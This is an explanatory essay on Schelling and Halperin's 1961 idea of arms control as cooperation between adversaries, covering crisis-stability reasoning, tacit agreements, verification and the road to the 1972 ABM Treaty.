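# Arms control as cooperation with the adversary: Schelling and Halperin's 1961 argument and its uses

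## What did Schelling and Halperin claim, and what view did they oppose?

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less violent if it comes, and less costly to prepare for. This cooperation might or might not reduce the number of weapons. They had the United States and the Soviet Union in mind. In the debate they were writing against, most people saw building up strength against an enemy and bargaining with that enemy to get rid of weapons as alternatives, rather than as parts of one policy.

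### The rivalry of the late 1950s

In 1945 no foreign power could do the United States serious harm. By 1960 the Soviet Union could kill tens of millions of Americans. In *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of *Daedalus*, the mathematician Donald Brennan estimated that it might be able to kill nine in ten by the end of the 1960s. Some of the new thermonuclear bombs were about a thousand times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb. Analysts studying a hypothetical attack for congressional hearings in 1959 estimated that 263 bombs would kill 50 million people. Brennan added that the Soviet Union had lost its safety just as fast, because its leaders could not rule out an American attack through accident, misunderstanding or a decision made in a crisis.

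Both governments relied on deterrence, which means discouraging an opponent from attacking by threatening to punish him. Against nuclear attack, the threat is to retaliate with a retaliatory force, the bombers and missiles a country would use to strike back. Strategists had begun to worry that this force was itself an easy target. An enemy who made a first strike, without warning, might destroy so much of it that the remainder could do him little harm. If he expected that result, the threat would no longer deter him. The remedy was a secure retaliatory force, with enough weapons under concrete, on the move or hidden in submarines to survive a first strike and retaliate.

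Diplomats had little to show for fifteen years of talks. Eisenhower's government discussed an end to nuclear tests and safeguards against surprise attack. Michael Krepon recalls in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019) that Washington and Moscow also offered plans for general and complete disarmament, but each deliberately put the steps in an order the other would reject. Jerome Wiesner, a member of the President's Science Advisory Committee, complained in *Daedalus* that American delegations went to the conferences on tests and surprise attack poorly prepared on technical matters and without a definite national position.

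Many Americans thought such talks pointless anyway. Robert Bowie, who directed Harvard's Center for International Affairs, set out their reasons in Daedalus. They held that armaments only reflect political hostility, so a government should settle the quarrel before it tries to regulate weapons. They also argued that Communist leaders considered the conflict irreconcilable and would not keep a bargain, since the Soviet Union had broken nonaggression treaties when it overran its share of Poland in 1939 and the Baltic states in 1940.

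Advocates of disarmament, by contrast, saw armaments as the major cause of instability and conflict, as Larsen and Wirtz explain in *Arms Control and Cooperative Security* (2009). Robert Jervis writes in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991) that these advocates usually expected disarmament to bring about the political improvement that the sceptics wanted first. Both camps assumed that arming and negotiating about arms worked against each other.

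### The book and its definition

Schelling came to the study of nuclear weapons from economics and government service. He had helped run the Marshall Plan in Europe, taught at Yale and spent time at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the military, before he moved to Harvard in 1959. In 2005 he received the Nobel Prize in economics for applying game theory to conflict and cooperation. Halperin took a course on nuclear deterrence as a student at Columbia and then went to Yale, where he met Schelling, who was visiting to give a talk. Schelling then brought him to Harvard. According to Arms Control Wonk, Halperin wanted the book and badgered Schelling until he agreed to write a primer on the whole subject, which existing essays covered only in parts.

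Schelling and Halperin's material came from a summer study that the American Academy organised in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1960. Participants included the physicists Hans Bethe and Victor Weisskopf and the lawyer Louis Sohn, according to Krepon in Arms Control Wonk's *Endless Summer* (2012). Lewis notes in *Summer Study on Arms Control 1960* (2010) that anyone who wanted the volume of collected papers had to ask the Academy in writing and explain why they needed it. In the autumn of 1960, Schelling and Halperin tried out their chapters on a joint Harvard–MIT seminar, several of whose members soon held posts under President Kennedy, David Atkinson recounts in the Weatherhead Center's *The Power of Restraint in the “Golden Age” of Arms Control* (2017).

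In Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), Krepon judged that the resulting definition was still the most widely used. Schelling and Halperin described arms control as an "enlargement on the scope of military strategy". It rests, they wrote, on the recognition that a country's military relation with potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition". Rivals share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, holding down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the scope and violence of a war if one breaks out.

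Schelling used game theory to make this point in an article published the same year, *The Future of Arms Control*. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. He argued that military preparations, and war itself, are non-zero-sum. Two countries can both end up worse off than necessary, so both can gain from an arrangement that avoids the loss.

The first objective concerns only a war that neither side wants, so it does not cover a government that has already decided to attack. Brennan wrote in Daedalus that such a government would sign an agreement only to improve its position for the war it was planning, though he reported that another student of the subject saw some room for agreement even then. The case for this objective therefore depended heavily on what one believed about Moscow's intentions. Brennan judged the Soviet leaders to be skilful opportunists with no doctrine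 of preventive war, partly because they held no drills for evacuating their largest cities. The objective of limiting a war's violence applies when deterrence has already failed, and it requires enemies to cooperate while they fight. The armies of World War II had done this when they refrained from using gas against each other, which Brennan counted as arms control.

### Two postulates

Jervis found two postulates in the book and in the writing around it. The first, which he called fundamental, is that hostile states almost always have important common interests in military policy itself. This is a stronger claim than that enemies will find something to negotiate about, which, as Jervis observes, even hardened cold warriors accepted. Schelling and Halperin saw a common interest in the area where conflict was commonly thought to be sharpest. They held that the United States had to care about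 the state of Soviet forces for the sake of mutual safety, as well as for competitive advantage.

In the late 1950s it was awkward for an American to say that the United States had common interests with Moscow. Memories of McCarthyism were vivid, and such talk could sound like softness on Communism at a time when the Soviet Union seemed to be gaining in almost every field. Liberals attacked Eisenhower as much for failing to build a vigorous military posture as for his clumsy diplomacy. Jervis argues that a change in the purpose of armed force made room for the idea. The strategist Bernard Brodie had written that the chief purpose of the military establishment had so far been to win wars and must from now on be to avert them. Governments that mainly want to avoid a war have something to offer each other, which they would not have if both were bent on winning it.

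The second postulate is that arms control is part of sound military policy, not an alternative to it. Near the end of the book, Schelling and Halperin wrote that the aims of the two "should be substantially the same". This startled a different audience, the scholars who worried about war and had not thought of the armed services as allies. The two postulates are linked, because if every Soviet loss were an American gain, the best American policy would be whatever hurt the Soviet Union most, and no measure could be both good arms control and good strategy.

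Schelling and Halperin hedged the second claim more than its later reputation suggests. They wrote that arms control "properly conceived" is "not necessarily" hostile to a military policy "properly conceived", so a defender can blame almost any clash between the two on a faulty conception of one or the other. On Jervis's reading, the claim's real content is the premise that defeating the enemy's army can no longer be the dominant goal in war. He found that the early arms controllers never made this premise fully explicit, and that later disputes over arms control often depended on it without stating it. He added that the first postulate can still hold against a highly aggressive state, because both sides need to avoid all-out war, but that in many areas good military policy will then not be good arms control.

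### What disarmament leaves out

People who seek disarmament want to reduce or abolish weapons as a goal in itself, so they judge a proposal good if it lowers the number of weapons. That test was already hard to apply to the talks on surprise attack. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, Schelling (1960) pointed out that governments still listed the subject under disarmament, even though the measures they were discussing would make each side's retaliatory force safer. He thought it an open question whether enemies should negotiate for more arms, fewer arms or different kinds.

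A country that moves its missiles from exposed sites into submarines, for example, may own as many as before, or more, while giving its rival less to gain from a first strike. According to notes that Krepon reproduces in Arms Control Wonk, Schelling remarked at the summer study that an arms race might have no limit if each side built forces to strike first, but might level off if each built forces to strike back. A government that has to guess how many missiles its rival has may guess too high and build too many, so Schelling suggested in Daedalus that the Soviet Union might benefit from letting Americans know the truth.

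Cooperation did not need a treaty either. One side could change its own forces or refrain from some action for as long as the other did the same. Such a tacit agreement was in force in 1960, when both powers had stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing anything. Brennan's favourite example was the unarmed border between the United States and Canada. He conceded in Daedalus that many of his colleagues wanted to reserve the term "arms control" for explicit agreements, and Bowie did so, defining it as any agreement among several powers to regulate some aspect of their military capability.

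Saving money is one of the definition's three objectives, but Brennan expected arms control to cost more than existing policy because inspection would use up any savings from modest reductions. A measure can thus serve one objective while working against another, and the definition contains no rule for trading them off.

Schelling and Halperin wrote that people know too much for anyone to eradicate the human capacity for self-destruction, and that the task is to keep it under control. They also proposed no final state of the world. Halperin went further in December 1961. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Necessity of First Strike Increases Threat* (1961), he told an audience that invulnerable, slow-reacting forces on both sides were probably a safer defence against war than total disarmament.

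Many disarmers saw Schelling and Halperin as traitors to the cause, Larsen and Wirtz write, and the sociologist Irving Horowitz called Schelling and others like him "new civilian militarists". Schelling told Atkinson, who interviewed him in 2005 for the Weatherhead Center, that he did not mind being called a Cold Warrior but had wanted deterrence to work "in both directions". The historian Benjamin Wilson has since made a broader version of the disarmers' charge. Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025) reports his argument that the science advisers who promoted arms control looked progressive but ended up protecting existing arrangements and shutting out more radical change. His criticism concerns what the arms controllers displaced and does not address their claim that enemies have military interests in common.

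Soviet diplomats had their own suspicion of arms control, partly because of how the term translated. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control* explains that the Russian word *kontrol* means only checking or counting, so the English phrase suggested to them that the West wanted to inspect Soviet weapons without giving up any.

### How new the idea was

Few of the book's individual ideas were new. American policymakers had begun to turn from general disarmament to partial measures in the mid-1950s. According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, a mixed community of physicists and social scientists had made arms control a field of its own by the end of the decade. Brennan's 1960 essay had already defined arms control as a cooperative approach to armament policy, and it allowed for tacit measures and for increases in some weapons. Henry Kissinger, then at Harvard, wrote in the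 same period that the goal was to maintain an equilibrium between retaliatory forces, while others hoped to eliminate them. Schelling and Halperin combined these ideas into one argument. Brennan could hardly have done so as the editor of essays by more than twenty people who disagreed.

The closest parallel to Schelling and Halperin's argument came from Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar working in Britain. In *The Control of the Arms Race* (1961), he defined arms control as restraint that states exercise internationally on their armaments policy, covering the level of weapons and also their character, deployment and use. Schelling and the strategist Albert Wohlstetter both belonged to the study group convened to help him, as Krepon (2012) records in *Hedley Bull*. Krepon sees similarities to Schelling and Halperin in Bull's conclusions, and the two books do define arms control in similar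 ways, but they differ in emphasis on the causes of war. Bull held that arms races generally arise from political conflicts and subside with them, and that arms control will not last unless certain political conditions hold. Schelling and Halperin took military technology and military expectations to be a main determinant of how likely war was, in a passage quoted by Gavin (2026) in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*. Bull did allow that some kinds and deployments of weapons make a decision for war more likely, so the difference is one of degree, but it affects how much anyone can expect from changing the weapons while the political conflict continues.

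Historians also disagree about who first had the idea of stability, the notion that forces can be arranged so that neither side has much reason to start a nuclear war. Gavin names Brodie, Wohlstetter and Schelling as candidates. Wohlstetter stressed the link between stability and weapons that can survive an attack, while Schelling and Brodie, at least initially, did not. Schelling later acknowledged that Wohlstetter's 1959 article, "The Delicate Balance of Terror", had deeply influenced him.

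## How can enemies gain by cooperating over weapons?

Two governments that both want peace can still go to war if each fears that the other is about to attack. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, compared them to a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, and may fire first in self-defence. If both men were sure of living long enough to shoot back, neither would gain much by firing first. Governments can change their weapons so that they could strike back after an attack, and each benefits when the other does so too.

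### When fear makes an attack worthwhile

In a talk published as *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, worked out how much a country must fear being attacked before attacking becomes its better choice. The reasoning below follows his and uses his letter q. The other letters and the illustrative numbers do not come from him, Schelling or Halperin.

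Take the decision from Moscow's side. Let P be the value of continued peace, F the value of a war in which the Soviet Union strikes first, and S the value of a war in which the United States strikes first. Let q be the chance, as Soviet leaders see it, that the United States will attack. If they strike, they get F. If they wait, they get peace with probability 1 − q and an American attack with probability q, which is worth (1 − q)P + qS on average. Striking is better when F is greater than that average, or, after rearranging, when

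q > (P − F)/(P − S).

Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk". Suppose that P = 0, F = −50 and S = −100, so that striking first halves the loss from war. The threshold is 50/100, or 0.5, so Soviet leaders should attack if they think an American attack is more likely than not. Now suppose that the United States moves its missiles into submarines, where a Soviet attack would destroy few of them. Striking first would bring heavy retaliation, so F falls to −90. The threshold rises to 0.9, and Soviet leaders would do better by striking only if they thought an American attack was more than 90% likely.

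The United States also gains if Soviet missiles are safe. If F is again −50 and better protection for Soviet forces raises S from −100 to −60, the threshold rises to 50/60, or about 0.83, because Moscow now risks less by waiting to see whether an alarm is real. Schelling made the same point in words: if the Russians have to worry about a surprise attack on their forces, Americans have to worry about it too. When both thresholds are high, neither side has a strong reason to attack first, even when war seems likely. Strategists call this crisis stability.

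### How one side's fear feeds the other's

Schelling wanted to know whether fear could build on itself, with each side growing more likely to attack because it expected the other to be more afraid. In his first model, fear either adds nothing to the original danger or makes war certain. The model assumes that both players calculate coolly and know how likely each is to attack through error or irrationality. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and simultaneous attack 0. With these values, a player does better to attack if the chance of being attacked is above 0.5. If each player has a 0.2 chance of attacking without good reason, both otherwise hold back. If one player's chance is 0.8, the other has to strike in self-defence, and the first, foreseeing this, attacks even when he is being rational.

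Fear can grow by degrees if people become more likely to shoot as they become more nervous. Schelling saw the same problem in military warning systems. Officers who act on weak evidence are less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to mistake a flock of birds for bombers. A government that grows more afraid will therefore accept a higher risk of attacking by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear and may do the same. The process settles down or runs out of control, depending on how strongly each side reacts.

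Both governments would be safer if they agreed to react more slowly, but neither could easily check that the other was complying, because the agreement would cover orders on how to read a radar screen in a future emergency. Schelling therefore looked for changes that an enemy could see. A government might reduce its ability to attack by surprise, or a richer one might pay for its enemy's warning system. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they cannot do business.

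Later models differ on how dangerous this fear is. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, studied states that decide whether to acquire new weapons without knowing how willing the other is to arm. Almost every state in the model prefers that neither side arms, but would arm if it expected the other to. Even a tiny chance that the rival will arm regardless can then make an arms race certain, because each side also has to allow for the other's fear. Baliga and Sjöström also found that talk can help states avoid this result if the chance is small enough, even though states lose nothing by talking and aren't bound by what they say. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, identified four conditions under which a crisis is completely stable even though striking first carries an advantage. The advantage therefore leads to war only if leaders also think war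 is likely enough.

The outbreak of war in 1914 offers a rough comparison. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, describes how both sides believed that whoever moved first on land could disrupt the other's mobilisation. At sea, everyone knew that submarines, mines and coastal fortifications made a quick attack on the enemy's fleet impossible. The armies rushed at each other, while the navies prepared to defend themselves. This contrast fits the model well, since the governments and the quarrel were the same on land and at sea. But it does not show that fear of moving second caused the war, and Jervis later warned that the history is ambiguous and fiercely disputed.

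### Why fewer weapons can be more dangerous

Suppose that each attacking warhead has a 0.9 chance of destroying its target, and that each side has ten missiles with one warhead apiece. An attacker who fires one warhead at each enemy missile can expect one of the ten to survive, and has about a 35% chance of destroying them all. If each side has 200 missiles instead, the attacker can expect 20 to survive, has virtually no chance of destroying them all, and has used up his entire force to destroy 180. A treaty that cut both forces from 200 missiles to ten would therefore give each side more reason to fear a first strike, even though a supporter of disarmament would welcome the cut.

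Schelling made the same point using an example with less accurate missiles. He assumed that a country needed 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and that each attacking missile had an even chance of destroying one. Against a country with 200 missiles, the attacker would need just over 200 to leave fewer than 100. Against 400 it would need more than 800, and against 800 more than 2,400. With larger forces, a government that secretly built extra missiles would therefore have to build far more before it gained a decisive advantage. Schelling called the example much too specialised to be a strong argument for arms races. It also assumes that the attacker cannot see which missiles it has already hit and aim again at the rest.

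Schelling applied similar reasoning to complete disarmament in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, his essay of the same year. If neither side has any weapons, a few hidden or quickly built ones could give it a large advantage. A race to rearm might therefore be more violent when it starts from a low level. He thought Americans had reacted calmly to the first Soviet satellite because they felt they had enough weapons that no single new achievement would upset the balance.

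The design of the weapons can matter even more than their number. If each of the 200 missiles carries three warheads, an attacker who uses them all can aim three warheads at every target. Each enemy missile then has a 0.001 chance of surviving, so on average only 0.2 of the 200 survive. Alternatively, the attacker could aim one warhead at each target, which would take only 67 missiles and leave 133 in reserve. This danger outlasted the Cold War. The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2010 supported removing extra warheads from land-based missiles to reduce the incentive to strike first (Carnegie Endowment, 2013).

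Submarine missiles pose less of a problem. They are hard to find, and in Jervis's account the main weapon against a missile submarine is an anti-submarine force, so a government can add submarine missiles without threatening its rival's. It could also show restraint by giving up research into hunting submarines. But it may need that research to learn whether its own boats are safe, and anti-submarine forces to protect its ships. Schelling had recognised this dilemma in 1960. He thought the US Navy had to search hard for ways to detect submarines while Americans hoped there were none.

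Ellsberg used the critical risk to show how a larger arsenal could make its owner less safe. If the United States put exposed, slow-reacting missiles in Europe, Soviet forces could easily destroy them in a first strike, so the missiles would hardly make that option worse for Moscow. But they could do great damage if the United States fired first, so Moscow would have more to lose by waiting, and its threshold for striking first would fall. Soviet leaders might also think an American attack more likely, because the United States would gain more by striking first.

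By this reasoning, Schelling counted a weapon that can destroy cities but not missiles as defensive, because it gives its owner little reason to strike first. He likened the nuclear balance to an exchange of hostages, in which each side holds the other's population. Each side can devastate the other even after being attacked, a condition known as mutual vulnerability. A government that tried to protect its cities might alarm its rival, because a government with protected cities would have less to fear from retaliation if it struck first.

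This stability might also leave allies less secure. The United States used the threat of nuclear war to deter attacks on Western Europe as well as on itself, a policy called extended deterrence. If the United States could not hope to escape Soviet retaliation, Moscow might doubt that it would carry out that threat. Schelling replied that a threat of limited reprisal might become more believable, because neither side would be as quick to mistake a small strike for the start of an all-out attack. But he admitted that a war of reprisals might be harder to limit than a local war. In a passage that Jervis quotes, Schelling and Halperin accepted that agreements might make local wars more likely and thought this could be a reasonable tradeoff for making total war less likely.

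### Restraint without trust or a treaty

Enemies do not have to trust each other to make such changes. Schelling argued in the essay that they might find it hard to reach an understanding unless they could openly acknowledge their distrust. Ancient despots who hated each other exchanged hostages, drank from the same glass and even exchanged spies so that each could get reliable information. An arms agreement could likewise work because each side expected that if it broke the agreement, the other would too.

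Schelling thought the unsigned halt in nuclear testing already worked this way. Each government probably held back because it expected the other to resume testing if it did. The United States had no right to inspect Soviet sites, but Schelling guessed that the Soviet Union had kept to the halt, except perhaps for the tests easiest to disguise. He conceded that the arrangement was tentative and conditional, but said a signed treaty might be too. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. This supports his explanation of why the halt had held, but not his hope that it might last.

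He found other examples of tacit agreement in how the two powers used their forces. Their bombers on patrol seemed not to cross certain lines. Neither side jammed the other's military communications or fought a secret war against its submarines. In limited wars, both respected distinctions such as that between sending an ally weapons and sending it troops. He cautiously added that they might also fight such a war without nuclear weapons, although both governments often denied that they could.

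Limits of this kind have to be simple, because nobody has written down what they mean. Two enemies are much more likely to settle on using no nuclear weapons than on using only small ones or hitting only certain targets. For the same reason, Schelling expected a halt to all tests to last longer than a halt to some. A simple rule may suit one side better than the other, but he thought it appealed partly because neither side had designed it.

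A government that relies on tacit agreement also has to make its purpose clear through its actions. If the United States spent heavily on safer, slower-reacting missiles, Soviet leaders might see only a larger military budget. Bombers kept in the air to protect them from attack might seem to be preparing to attack, so Schelling suggested flight patterns that clearly served safety rather than speed. He doubted that the American bureaucracy and Congress could hold to one philosophy and convey it accurately to a suspicious enemy, though he thought it worth trying.

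Deciding which measures to propose was harder still. Schelling wanted analysts to judge each one by its effect on the danger of war, and he expected even experts to disagree. Reconnaissance satellites might warn a country of an attack or help an attacker find targets. Very accurate missiles would be useful in a first strike, but they might also let a country base its missiles on vehicles that an enemy could not find. An analysis could go out of date before diplomats finished negotiating. This had just happened in the test-ban talks. Between two conferences, someone discovered how to muffle an underground explosion and hide it from detectors.

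Narrow measures are also harder to balance. One limit may hurt the United States more and another the Soviet Union, so a large package is more likely to balance out. Once analysts divide the package into pieces small enough to study, each piece may favour one side too much for the other to accept. Schelling noted that Americans argued more about whether a ban on small tests was in their interest than about whether a ban on all tests was. His advice on analysis can also conflict with his advice on tacit agreement, since careful study may favour a fine distinction that two governments could never settle on without talking.

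### What inspection is for

Verification means gathering and judging evidence of whether the other side is keeping an agreement. People usually imagine inspectors trying to catch a cheat. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling gave them the second job of helping an innocent government prove that it was not about to attack. That job matters most in a crisis, when inspectors don't have time to search for hidden weapons and infer from finding none that all is well, so they need direct evidence of what the forces are doing.

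Schelling took an example from the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. A meteor appears on Soviet radar, and Soviet bombers set out for the United States. American bombers take off in reply, and the two fleets notice each other over the Arctic. Each government would want to turn back only if the other did too. They would have only hours to agree on a sequence in which each could watch the other withdraw. Schelling therefore wanted them to work out procedures beforehand. He suggested giving the inspectors for a test ban more staff and better communications than the ban required, so that they could help in such an emergency. Soviet observers stationed around the United States could also report home at once if Moscow had a false alarm.

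Too much inspection could be dangerous as well. Hurricane winds had once immobilised a large part of the American bomber force. The Soviet government could not easily exploit the general possibility of such an event, but inspectors reporting it as it happened would have told Moscow that it had a few days in which to attack. Inspectors who can always find mobile missiles also make them easier to destroy. Schelling also doubted that inspection alone could prevent a surprise attack. President Eisenhower had proposed in 1955 that each side photograph the other's territory from the air, but missiles would eventually require observers to report suspicious activity within minutes and without causing false alarms.

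Schelling thought that enemies might need verification even after a nuclear war had begun. He considered ending such a war by agreement an enormous act of arms control. If the Soviet government offered to surrender, Americans would have to decide whether the offer was sincere or a way to gain an hour to prepare another strike. Unless both sides had already thought about how to prove that such an offer was sincere, they might go on fighting until they ran out of weapons.

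### How much a government values peace

Most of these measures work by changing F and S, the results of striking first and of waiting too long. Analysts of crisis stability usually concentrated on the gap between them, the first-strike advantage. Jervis objected that they neglected P. Unless a government is certain that war is coming, its decision also depends on how well it expects to do if peace lasts.

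In the first example, F = −50 and S = −100. If the government expects continued peace to bring a steep decline, so that P = −40 instead of 0, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 10/60, or about 0.17. The weapons are the same, but the government should now attack if it sees a one-in-five chance that its enemy will. When a government expects such a decline, even a small first-strike advantage can be dangerous. If P = −80, F = −90 and S = −100, the threshold is 0.5, the same as in the first example, where striking first halved the government's losses. A government that is content and optimistic may hold back despite a large advantage. If P = 100, F = −50 and S = −100, its threshold is 0.75.

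Jervis's objection applies more to how arms controllers used this reasoning than to the reasoning itself. Ellsberg had already noted that defeat in a limited war, the loss of allies or an uprising at home could weaken deterrence by making peace look worse to Soviet leaders. But arms controllers could do much more about exposed missiles than about any of these, and Jervis found that they paid less attention to preventive war, in which a government attacks because it believes its position will only get worse. He argued more broadly that political conflicts cause most wars, but he also observed that one side's misguided military policy can convince the other that its future is bleak unless it fights. Restraint over weapons may therefore raise P as well, though it cannot bring back a lost ally or end an uprising.

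## How far did the idea shape Cold War policy, and did it work?

Schelling told Atkinson, for the Weatherhead Center, that Kennedy's officials had his and Halperin's book within two weeks of the inauguration in January 1961. Five members of the seminar that had discussed its chapters took important posts in the administration: Walt Rostow, Henry Rowen, Carl Kaysen, Abram Chayes and McGeorge Bundy, who became national security adviser. Atkinson thinks one can rarely trace the influence of academic research on an administration so directly. But this shows only that officials knew the argument, not that they acted on it.

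Schelling also advised the government himself. In the spring of 1961 he led a panel on war by accident, miscalculation or surprise attack, which reported in May to John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser. Gavin quotes the panel's view that these dangers "comprise the problem of general war", and objects that this made general war a technical problem, which governments could solve by changing their weapons, and left little room for the political quarrels behind it. Schelling had also seen the value of an instant link between the Kremlin and the White House. The two governments agreed to set one up in 1963, but his advice was not the only reason, because slow messages had hampered them in the Cuban missile crisis.

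### The road to the 1972 agreements

Concern about West Germany did more than fear of surprise attack to produce the first major treaty. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, traces the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 to Soviet anxiety that West Germany might acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, which made it far harder for a country without the bomb to develop one. It also rested on an unwritten understanding that Moscow would leave West Berlin alone while West Germany stayed non-nuclear. Both powers then backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 because each expected to lose influence if the bomb spread. These treaties fit Schelling and Halperin's claim that enemies have military interests in common, but neither made American or Soviet missiles safer from attack.

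Limits on missile defence followed much more directly from the theory. Suppose each side has 200 single-warhead missiles and enough interceptors to stop 20 warheads. The interceptors would make little difference against an attack by all 200. But if a country struck first and destroyed 180 of its enemy's missiles, it could then stop all 20 that the enemy fired back. The defence helps the side that attacks first far more, so it makes striking first more attractive, and less fear is needed to justify an attack. The enemy can respond by building more missiles, and may do so even if the interceptors work badly, because it cannot be sure they will fail. According to Gavin, Soviet officials found it bizarre that anyone would call a defensive weapon destabilising.

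When President Nixon took office in 1969, the Soviet Union was catching up with the United States in long-range missiles, and he wanted an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system to trade for a halt to the Soviet build-up. In August 1969 the Senate approved funding for it by a single vote, after critics attacked the system as expensive and unlikely to work. Cameron recounts that the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) then stalled. Soviet negotiators wanted to limit ABM systems, in which American technology was ahead, but asked for concessions on offensive weapons that Washington would not make. In May 1971 the two sides agreed to combine a treaty on missile defence with looser measures on offensive missiles.

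Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed both agreements in Moscow in May 1972. The ABM Treaty had no end date. It banned nationwide missile defences and allowed each country two defended sites, which a later protocol cut to one. The Interim Agreement froze launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles for five years, at about 1,050 for the United States and 1,600 for the Soviet Union. It capped submarine launchers at 656 American and 740 Soviet, or at 710 and 950 if the two countries scrapped older launchers to make room. Henry Kissinger, who had been Nixon's national security adviser, explained the thinking of arms control's supporters in a 1983 essay for Time, *A New Approach to Arms Control*. If neither side had enough missiles to destroy the other's, neither would be tempted to try. But the Interim Agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. The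 Nixon administration expected to have about 3,200 separately aimed warheads on its missiles by the time the agreement expired.

### How the experts' ideas reached both governments

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that the ABM Treaty grew out of ideas that American experts had developed at home. He calls these experts an epistemic community, a network of people with recognised expertise who share beliefs about causes and want the same kind of policy. Nobody had experienced a war between two nuclear powers, so leaders relied on the experts' theories and models to judge what one would be like. The American government chose these ideas as its basis for negotiation. The ideas then spread to the Soviet Union, and the two governments built them into the treaty.

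Adler describes the arms controllers as several factions united by common rivals. Some came to the theory through practical work on defence. Jerome Wiesner, the presidential science adviser, had directed the staff of a 1957 government study of civil and missile defence, which convinced him that the country could not protect its people in a global nuclear war. Most senior American officers found the arms controllers' theories odd, since they seemed to imply that the United States should not aim at Soviet forces. The government therefore had competing advice to choose from, which supports Adler's view that the experts made a difference.

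The idea's influence on Soviet policy is harder to prove. Adler contrasts his account with theories that explain cooperation by the distribution of power, but those theories could also fit the Soviet case, because by 1972 the Soviet Union had roughly as many missile launchers as the United States. Soviet leaders who had learned the American theory would have wanted to limit ABM systems, but so would leaders who simply feared an American lead in the technology. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, points out that historians have few Soviet documents with which to judge such negotiations.

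### What Nixon believed

Many more documents are available on the American side, and they do not show that Nixon accepted the theory. Gavin argues from declassified records that Nixon wanted nuclear superiority and saw political advantages in playing "recklessly" in a crisis. Kissinger told a meeting that political conditions, not the arms race as such, had caused every crisis in history.

Nixon had other reasons to sign. He had hoped that the prospect of talks would lead Moscow to press North Vietnam for peace. By late 1970 that had failed, and the White House needed a success to show voters. Congress was also unwilling to pay for new weapons to match the Soviet build-up, so Nixon thought the agreements were the best he could get. Cameron contrasts his private doubts with what he said in public. A few weeks before the Moscow summit, Nixon complained privately that "No president could risk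 New York to save Tel Aviv or Bonn." On his return, he told Congress that the agreements made both nations safer by "reducing the causes of fear".

Maurer argues that successful agreements serve several purposes at once. People who sought disarmament could see the ABM Treaty as a first step, while arms controllers saw a permanent limit on a dangerous weapon. Officials who wanted an advantage over Moscow could use it to cap the Soviet build-up and move the competition into technology, where the United States was stronger. Schelling and Halperin's reasoning supplied terms that all three groups could support and language Nixon could use to defend them. The treaty's existence is therefore good evidence that the idea was useful to the government, though not that the president believed it.

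### The race in weapon quality

After 1972 both governments kept to the limits on numbers and spent heavily on better weapons. Gavin lists the American programmes: the large MX missile, the Trident D-5 submarine missile, the Pershing II, cruise missiles and the B-1 bomber. Several of these made it easier to find and destroy Soviet missiles. The Soviet Union aimed a new mobile missile, the SS-20, at Western Europe, and NATO's plan to deploy its own missiles in response led to the last major crisis of the Cold War.

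The historian Susan Colbourn, whom Gavin cites, notes that the SS-20 met some of the tests American negotiators had proposed for a stabilising weapon. It was mobile, which made it hard to destroy. West Europeans nonetheless feared that a Soviet force aimed only at them would separate their defence from that of the United States.

The agreements encouraged some of this spending. Scoville (1977), a former official of the American arms control agency, had expected the ABM Treaty to reduce demand for offensive missiles, because neither side would need extra ones to overwhelm the other's defences. Instead, much of the money saved on defence went to offensive weapons, and supporters of the agreements had to approve new programmes in exchange for votes. According to *The SALT Process*, William Perry, then in charge of research at the Pentagon, told senators that the first SALT agreements had achieved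 a great deal on missile defence but had done essentially nothing to reduce offensive weapons.

Perry judged arms control by the number of weapons, which Schelling and Halperin had never promised to reduce. By their own standard, the results were mixed. Submarines gave both countries missiles that could survive an attack, but greater accuracy and multiple warheads made land-based missiles easier to destroy, the danger the theory was meant to help governments avoid.

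It is even harder to say whether the idea prevented a war. The two powers did not fight each other after 1972, but they had not done so before then either, when the United States had far more nuclear weapons and no such treaty existed. Gavin adds that their relations improved in 1963, while American superiority was still overwhelming, and broke down after the agreements that were meant to secure stability, though he does not claim that the agreements caused the decline. By 1976 Bernard Brodie thought a Soviet–American war was so unlikely that arms control should concentrate on saving money. Jervis replied that arms control might be one reason war was unlikely. Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk, goes further and credits the combination of deterrence and reassurance with preventing disaster. No one can know what would have happened without the treaties, so all three views remain possible.

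Gavin also doubts that the ABM Treaty was necessary. If each side could easily keep enough missiles to retaliate, a Soviet defence system would change little. The United States could have let the Soviets waste money on Galosh, the system around Moscow. Few American experts expected it to work, and the United States could have countered it cheaply if it did. Arms controllers disagreed on this point. Wohlstetter thought the nuclear balance was delicate, while others thought a few surviving weapons were enough to deter anyone.

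### Weapons and political conflict

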